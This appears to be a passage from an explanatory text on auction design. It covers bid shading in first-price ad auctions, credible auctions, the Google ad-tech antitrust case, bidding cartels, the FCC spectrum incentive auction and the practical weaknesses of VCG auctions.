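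After a switch to first-price auctions, budgets can lower bids in a way that looks like shading. If bids stay the same and prices rise, a campaign spends its money sooner, and software that spreads a budget over the month will lower its bids, even though nobody has worked out the best response to the new rule. The ads that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied don't fit this explanation well, because on average they won more than twice as many auctions in each of the first two months, at higher prices. Alcobendas and Zeithammer couldn't see the campaign settings, but spending on that scale suggests that some clients had increased their budgets, which could itself have raised bids. It would be a strange coincidence, however, if budgets had grown for most of the 11 ads just when the auction rule changed.

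Inferring an advertiser's valuation from its bid also requires knowing its goal. Many demand-side platforms try to maximise return on investment, the profit on each dollar spent, instead of total profit. In a first-price auction with three bidders whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, profit-maximising bidders each bid two-thirds of their valuations, while bidders who maximise expected return bid half. If a bidder with valuation v faces two rivals who bid half their valuations, a bid of b wins with probability 4b². The expected return is then 4b² · (v − b)/b, or 4b(v − b), which is highest at b = v/2. A researcher who sees a return-maximising bidder bid 0.45 and assumes profit maximisation will infer a valuation of 0.675 when the true one is 0.9.

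The seller in this example earns 0.375 on average, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction, where both kinds of bidder do best to bid their valuations. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* proves that, in its model, first-price auctions generally earn less when bidders maximise return on investment. Some ad exchanges reported large revenue losses after switching to first-price auctions. Those losses could come from bidders maximising return on investment, or from bidding programs drifting into low bids that resemble collusion, as they had in earlier simulations. In the paper's own experiments, several common learning algorithms competing under stable conditions moved towards the equilibrium bids with no sign of collusion. Real markets are less stable, and the paper doesn't rule out collusion there.

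Software defaults are the hardest to detect because a single firm's decision can change thousands of advertisers' bids on the same day. Goke and colleagues separated bidders who used the exchange's own software from the others, but an outsider usually can't see which program produced a bid. Even the advertiser may not control how the program bids. Executives told the trade publication Digiday that some demand-side platforms kept shading bids after clients had asked them to stop, because the platforms thought they knew better. Anyone inferring valuations from those bids would have to account for the platform's discount as well as the client's own strategy.

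## Case records: how truthful auctions have been run, and why VCG is rare

The proof that truthful bidding is optimal in a second-price auction assumes that the seller charges the runner-up's bid, which the winner can't see. Buyers in Dianat and Freer's experiment bid less when the seller could overcharge them.

### A seller who invents the second bid

Suppose Ana bids $100 for a painting and Ben bids $80. If the seller charges Ana $99 instead of $80 and claims that somebody else bid $99, she can't disprove it.

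*Credible Auctions* (Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, 2020) calls an auction credible if the seller can't earn more by breaking its rules in ways that no single bidder would notice. The paper assumes the seller talks to each bidder privately. The sealed second-price auction is not credible, as the $99 bill shows. The first-price auction is, because the winner knows her own bid and would notice if she were charged anything else.

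The ascending auction also passes, because the seller stops learning about the winner once her last rival leaves. Suppose the seller thinks each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Ben quits at $80, leaving only Ana. The seller could pretend that Ben is still in and let the price climb, but he knows only that Ana's valuation is above $80. If he takes the price to $90, she stays with probability ½, so he earns $45 on average instead of a certain $80. Even a one-dollar increase lowers his average to about $77. If he had read a sealed bid from Ana, he would know exactly how far he could go.

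The bluff would be profitable at low prices. If only Ana were left at $30, raising the price to $50 would earn about $36 on average, instead of $30. The optimal reserve removes this temptation because it starts the price at $50.

Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner, where bidders' valuations are drawn independently from one regular distribution. They prove that the only credible sealed-bid auction of this kind is the first-price auction with a reserve, and the only credible truthful one is the ascending auction with a reserve. No auction of this kind can therefore be sealed-bid, truthful and credible at once.

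The theorem depends on private communication, and a seller can limit his own ability to cheat by giving it up. In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg propose an auction in which each bidder submits an encrypted bid with a deposit. The seller shows everyone all the encrypted bids before any are opened. He can still add fake bids, but only before he knows the real ones. If a fake bid turns out to be the highest, he must either open it and lose the sale or leave it sealed and forfeit the deposit. Cheating is unprofitable if the deposit is large enough and very high valuations are rare enough.

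### Google's advertising exchange

The best-documented dispute about an operator's conduct concerns Google's display advertising business. Google owned the ad server that publishers used to choose among bids (DFP), the exchange that ran the auction (AdX) and the most popular tool advertisers used to bid (AdWords, later Google Ads). It could therefore profit at several points in the same sale, unlike the seller in the painting example, whose only interest is a high price.

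#### What the court found

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. The government failed to prove a third monopoly, in advertiser ad networks. Search Engine Roundtable lists four auction practices that the ruling held to be illegal ways of protecting the monopoly:

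- First Look let AdX buy an ad space before other exchanges could bid.
- Last Look let AdX bid after seeing the best competing offer.
- Dynamic revenue share let AdX change its fee from one ad to the next.
- Unified Pricing Rules, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for its rivals.

Last Look shows how such a practice makes bids unreliable as valuations. Suppose a bidder on another exchange values an ad slot at $6 and shades her bid to $5, as she should if she pays her own bid. An AdX bidder who values the slot at $5.50 can win it for $5.01. The first bidder loses to someone with a lower valuation because Google could read her sealed bid.

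The court judged these practices by their effect on competition between exchanges. Whether Google misled bidders about the price rule is a separate question, and most public information about it comes from complaints.

#### What the complaints allege

A suit led by the state of Texas alleges that Google's buying tool manipulated the second bid. Suppose two of the tool's clients bid $10 and $8 for an ad, and an outside bidder offers $5. Ignoring fees, the publisher should receive $8. According to the complaint, a Google programme called Project Bernanke lowered or dropped the second client's bid, so the publisher received $5. The tool allegedly still charged the winning client $8 and saved the difference to raise its clients' bids in other auctions. This is the reverse of the invented bid in the painting example, since the publisher is the one who loses money. A publisher who took the recorded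 price as the second-highest valuation would also underestimate that valuation by $3.

The complaint also alleges that Google used bidders' past bids to set individual reserve prices without telling them. A bidder who believed she was in an ordinary second-price auction would have kept bidding her true value while those bids raised the prices she paid later. Ana faced the same problem with the two prints.

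The third allegation concerns an internal note on dynamic revenue share, which called the auction "untruthful" because Google set its fee after seeing the bids and used the winner's own bid to price the ad. Suppose a publisher wants at least $1.00 for an ad and AdX normally keeps 20% of what the advertiser pays, so the advertiser must pay at least $1.25. If she values the ad at $1.50 and faces no rival, an honest bid wins it for $1.25. If she bids $1.05 instead, the normal fee would leave the publisher with 84 cents, so AdX cuts its fee to 5 cents and she wins the ad for $1.05. The two bids win the same ad at different prices, so the auction fails the first condition of the menu test.

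The court's finding covers this practice only as a way of beating other exchanges. The note and its description of bidders' incentives are still part of the allegations, which Google disputes.

A private suit raises the same doubt about bids sent to other exchanges. The exchange operator Index Exchange alleges that a 2017 programme, Project Poirot, cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while sending full-price bids to AdX (PPC Land, 2026). The programme worked through DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers. A rival that used those bids to estimate what advertisers would pay could have underestimated the amount by a factor of ten. Poirot is not among the four practices in the Virginia ruling, but the European Commission documents it alongside them in its September 2025 decision, which fined Google €2.95 billion. Google has asked a court to annul that decision.

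#### The case in late 2026

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema declined to break up Google's ad business. She also refused to make Google publish the code its ad server uses to pick the winning ad (Rijo 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). But she barred First Look and Last Look for display ads on the open web. Google must also end its Unified Pricing Rules, so publishers can again set a different minimum price for each bidder.

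The code mattered to publishers because they can't check the auction from outside. The Department of Justice's *Government Plaintiffs' Rebuttal* (2025), a set of courtroom slides arguing for a breakup, quotes a publisher's witness, Grant Whitmore, who compared the ad server to a pachinko machine: he sees the bids go in and the winner come out, but not the pins in between. Another witness, Jay Friedman, separated two problems: bidders need to know the auction logic, and somebody must check that the operator follows it without "secrets on the back end". Publishing the rule would solve only the first problem, and Akbarpour and Li's invented bid is an example of the second.

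The remedies partly address both. Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026), and the court prohibited bidding that favours Google's own products. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) criticises the order for lasting only six years and for exempting DV360, the tool in the Poirot allegation, from its data-sharing and interoperability requirements.

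After the full opinion became public in mid-September, the government left open an appeal of the refusal to break up Google, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail have also asked a New York judge not to pause their trial, arguing that Google's appeal won't disrupt it, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The ruling binds Google on the four practices in those private suits, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the practices harmed them and by how much.

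### Bidders who act together

Even with an honest operator, the proofs show only that a bidder cannot gain by lying on her own. Suppose Ana and Ben agree before the sale that he will stay away. Ana then buys the painting for Cleo's bid of $50 instead of Ben's $80, and she and Ben can share the $30 saved.

*A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses the records of a ring of eleven New York stamp dealers who bought at ascending auctions in the 1990s. Before each sale, the members sent sealed bids to an agent. The highest bidder on a lot won the right to bid for the ring, and the others stayed silent in return for payments. Those payments grew with the losers' own bids, so members had a reason to exaggerate what a lot was worth to them. Neither these bids nor the ones in the public auction showed the dealers' valuations, even though the public auction's format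 was truthful.

### Buying back television channels

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission ran an auction to move airwaves from television to mobile internet. It bought out 175 stations for about $10 billion and sold the cleared frequencies for about $19.8 billion.

Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who helped design the Federal Communications Commission's incentive auction, describe its buying side in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020). The Commission offered each station a high price to go off the air, then lowered it round by round. An owner could accept each new price or quit for good and keep broadcasting. After each round, software checked whether each station still in the auction could fit into the smaller set of channels left for television without interfering with the stations staying on the air. Once a station no longer fitted, its price froze,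 and the Commission paid the owner that price to go off the air.

Suppose an owner values her only station at $20 million. At any price above that, staying in can't hurt her, because she will either sell at a profit or quit later and keep her station. At any lower price, staying can only lead to a sale at a loss or another chance to quit. Honest bidding therefore meets Li's test for obvious dominance. The choice was less clear for an owner who would also consider a smaller payment for moving to a less desirable channel.

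VCG would have been much harder to run. It pays each station the difference between two totals, each of which requires solving a huge optimisation problem. If the totals were around $50 billion and the software came within 0.1% of the best answer, the error in a station's payment could be $50 million, more than many stations were worth. In the descending auction, when the software couldn't find a way to fit a station in time, the Commission froze that station's price. Freezing prices could make the purchase more expensive, but it gave no owner a reason to lie.

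#### Owners with several stations

Many owners had more than one station. Suppose the Commission needs two of four stations in a city. One owner has X and Y, which she values at $10 million and $15 million. Another has Z, which he values at $30 million, and a third has W, which he values at $60 million. If everyone is honest, W's owner quits at $60 million and Z's owner at $30 million, and the Commission buys X and Y for $30 million each. The owner of X and Y gains $35 million.

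If she withholds Y, only X, Z and W are in the auction. The price stops at $60 million, when W quits. She sells X for a gain of $50 million and keeps Y. The Commission pays $120 million instead of $60 million, and the city loses station Z, worth $30 million to its owner, instead of Y, worth $15 million.

In an obviously strategy-proof auction, the members of a group can't all gain by lying together. That holds here because Y, considered as a separate bidder, loses its $15 million gain. But one owner collects for both stations and cares only about the total, so the guarantee doesn't stop that owner from profiting by lying.

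*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much owners could gain by withholding some of their stations. Private equity firms had bought many stations before the auction. The paper used estimated station values to simulate the auction both with honest owners and with owners who withheld stations when that was profitable. Withholding raised the Commission's cost by 22%. A rule limiting which stations an owner could hold back could remove up to 80% of the distortion. The simulations depend on the estimated values and don't prove what particular owners did, but they show that an auction can be as simple as possible for an owner with one station and still reward strategy by an owner with several.

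### VCG with two licences

The VCG auction is more vulnerable to joint lies than the second-price auction, because with several items even losing bidders can profit from them. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences and has no use for just one. Two others each offer $2 billion for a single licence, and they win because their bids total $4 billion. Each winner pays the difference between the best total the other bidders could have had without her and the total they get with her. Both totals are $2 billion, so neither winner pays anything, and the government gets no money for two licences that the losing bidder would have bought for $2 billion.

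If one of the small bidders had stayed away, the government would have earned $2 billion. So an additional bidder can reduce VCG revenue to zero, although she cannot lower revenue in a second-price auction for one item.

Now suppose the small bidders value a licence at only $0.5 billion each. If everyone is honest, the large bidder wins and pays $1 billion. But if both small bidders claim $2 billion, they win and pay nothing, and welfare falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. Neither can gain by lying alone, because VCG is truthful. If one claims $2 billion and the other is honest, the liar wins but pays $1.5 billion for a licence worth $0.5 billion to her.

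A single bidder can get around this by bidding under two names. Suppose she values each licence at $0.5 billion, and each name claims $2 billion for one licence. She gets both for nothing. In a second-price auction for one item, a second name could only raise her price. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that when bidders want packages, no auction in which honest bidders never lose by taking part can be both always efficient and safe against false names.

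The problem arises because the large bidder has no use for one licence without the other. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if every bidder regards the items as substitutes, VCG revenue is never so low that the seller and some losing bidders would all prefer a different deal. Losing bidders then can't gain by lying together, and bidders can't gain by using false names. Few spectrum auctions meet this condition, because a network often needs licences in neighbouring regions.

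Several governments, including Britain's, have responded by raising VCG prices until no group of losers would have paid more. In the first example, the two winners must then pay at least $2 billion between them. Robert Day and Peter Cramton's version chooses the payments closest to the VCG prices, here $1 billion each. But the auction is then no longer truthful. If one winner reports $0.6 billion instead of $2 billion, her VCG price is zero and the other winner's is $1.4 billion. The two winners split the remaining $0.6 billion equally, so she pays $0.3 billion instead of $1 billion.

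### Rothkopf's objections and the advertising reply

*Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990), by the operations researcher Michael Rothkopf and two colleagues, gives two reasons why sellers avoid truthful auctions. Bidders fear that the seller will cheat, and they fear that others will use what an honest bid reveals against them. Suppose a builder truthfully offers to do a job for $8 million, wins, and is paid the next-lowest offer, $10 million. Her subcontractors and the union then know that she has $2 million to spare and can ask for part of it.

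Publicity can also be a problem for the seller. In 1990, New Zealand sold spectrum licences by second-price auction without reserve prices. According to the economist John McMillan, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Low prices were predictable with few bidders, and reserve prices would have helped. But voters could compare what each winner had bid with what it paid, and the government later changed the format.

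Rothkopf's *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007) added objections specific to VCG, including the number of packages bidders must value, the difficulty of computing the best allocation, bidders' limited capital and low revenue.

Online advertising is the main exception. Facebook sells ads through VCG auctions, and Google has used a version of VCG since 2012 for ads on other websites. Several of Rothkopf's objections don't apply there. An advertiser reports one number instead of a value for every package, and the platform finds the best allocation by sorting. Each advertiser wants only one slot on the page, so slots are substitutes and the two-licence example can't arise. Each auction involves very little money, and the public doesn't see the bids.

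Other objections to VCG do apply to ad auctions. Advertisers have budgets, so truthful bidding is no longer guaranteed to be their best strategy. They also reveal their valuations to a platform that can use them to set later reserve prices, and they can't see the code that computes what they pay. Facebook and Google show that a large company can run VCG profitably for advertisers who have to trust the company, but this is little evidence of how VCG would perform in a one-off sale of licences to bidders who want packages.

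Google also marketed its main search auction, GSP, in the mistaken belief that it was truthful. The company presented GSP as an application of Nobel Prize-winning theory that would spare advertisers the feeling that they had paid too much. According to Varian and Harris, Google considered replacing GSP with VCG in the summer of 2002. It shelved the idea because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing existing auction, VCG would be harder to explain, and advertisers would have to raise their usual bids.

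The earlier example of four advertisers and three slots illustrates the last reason. At the lowest equilibrium bids of $1.70, $1.44 and $1, the search engine earns $0.70 per search under GSP. If it switched to VCG and nobody changed their bids, it would earn $0.56, a fifth less. Revenue would return to $0.70 only once the advertisers raised their bids to their valuations of $4, $2 and $1.
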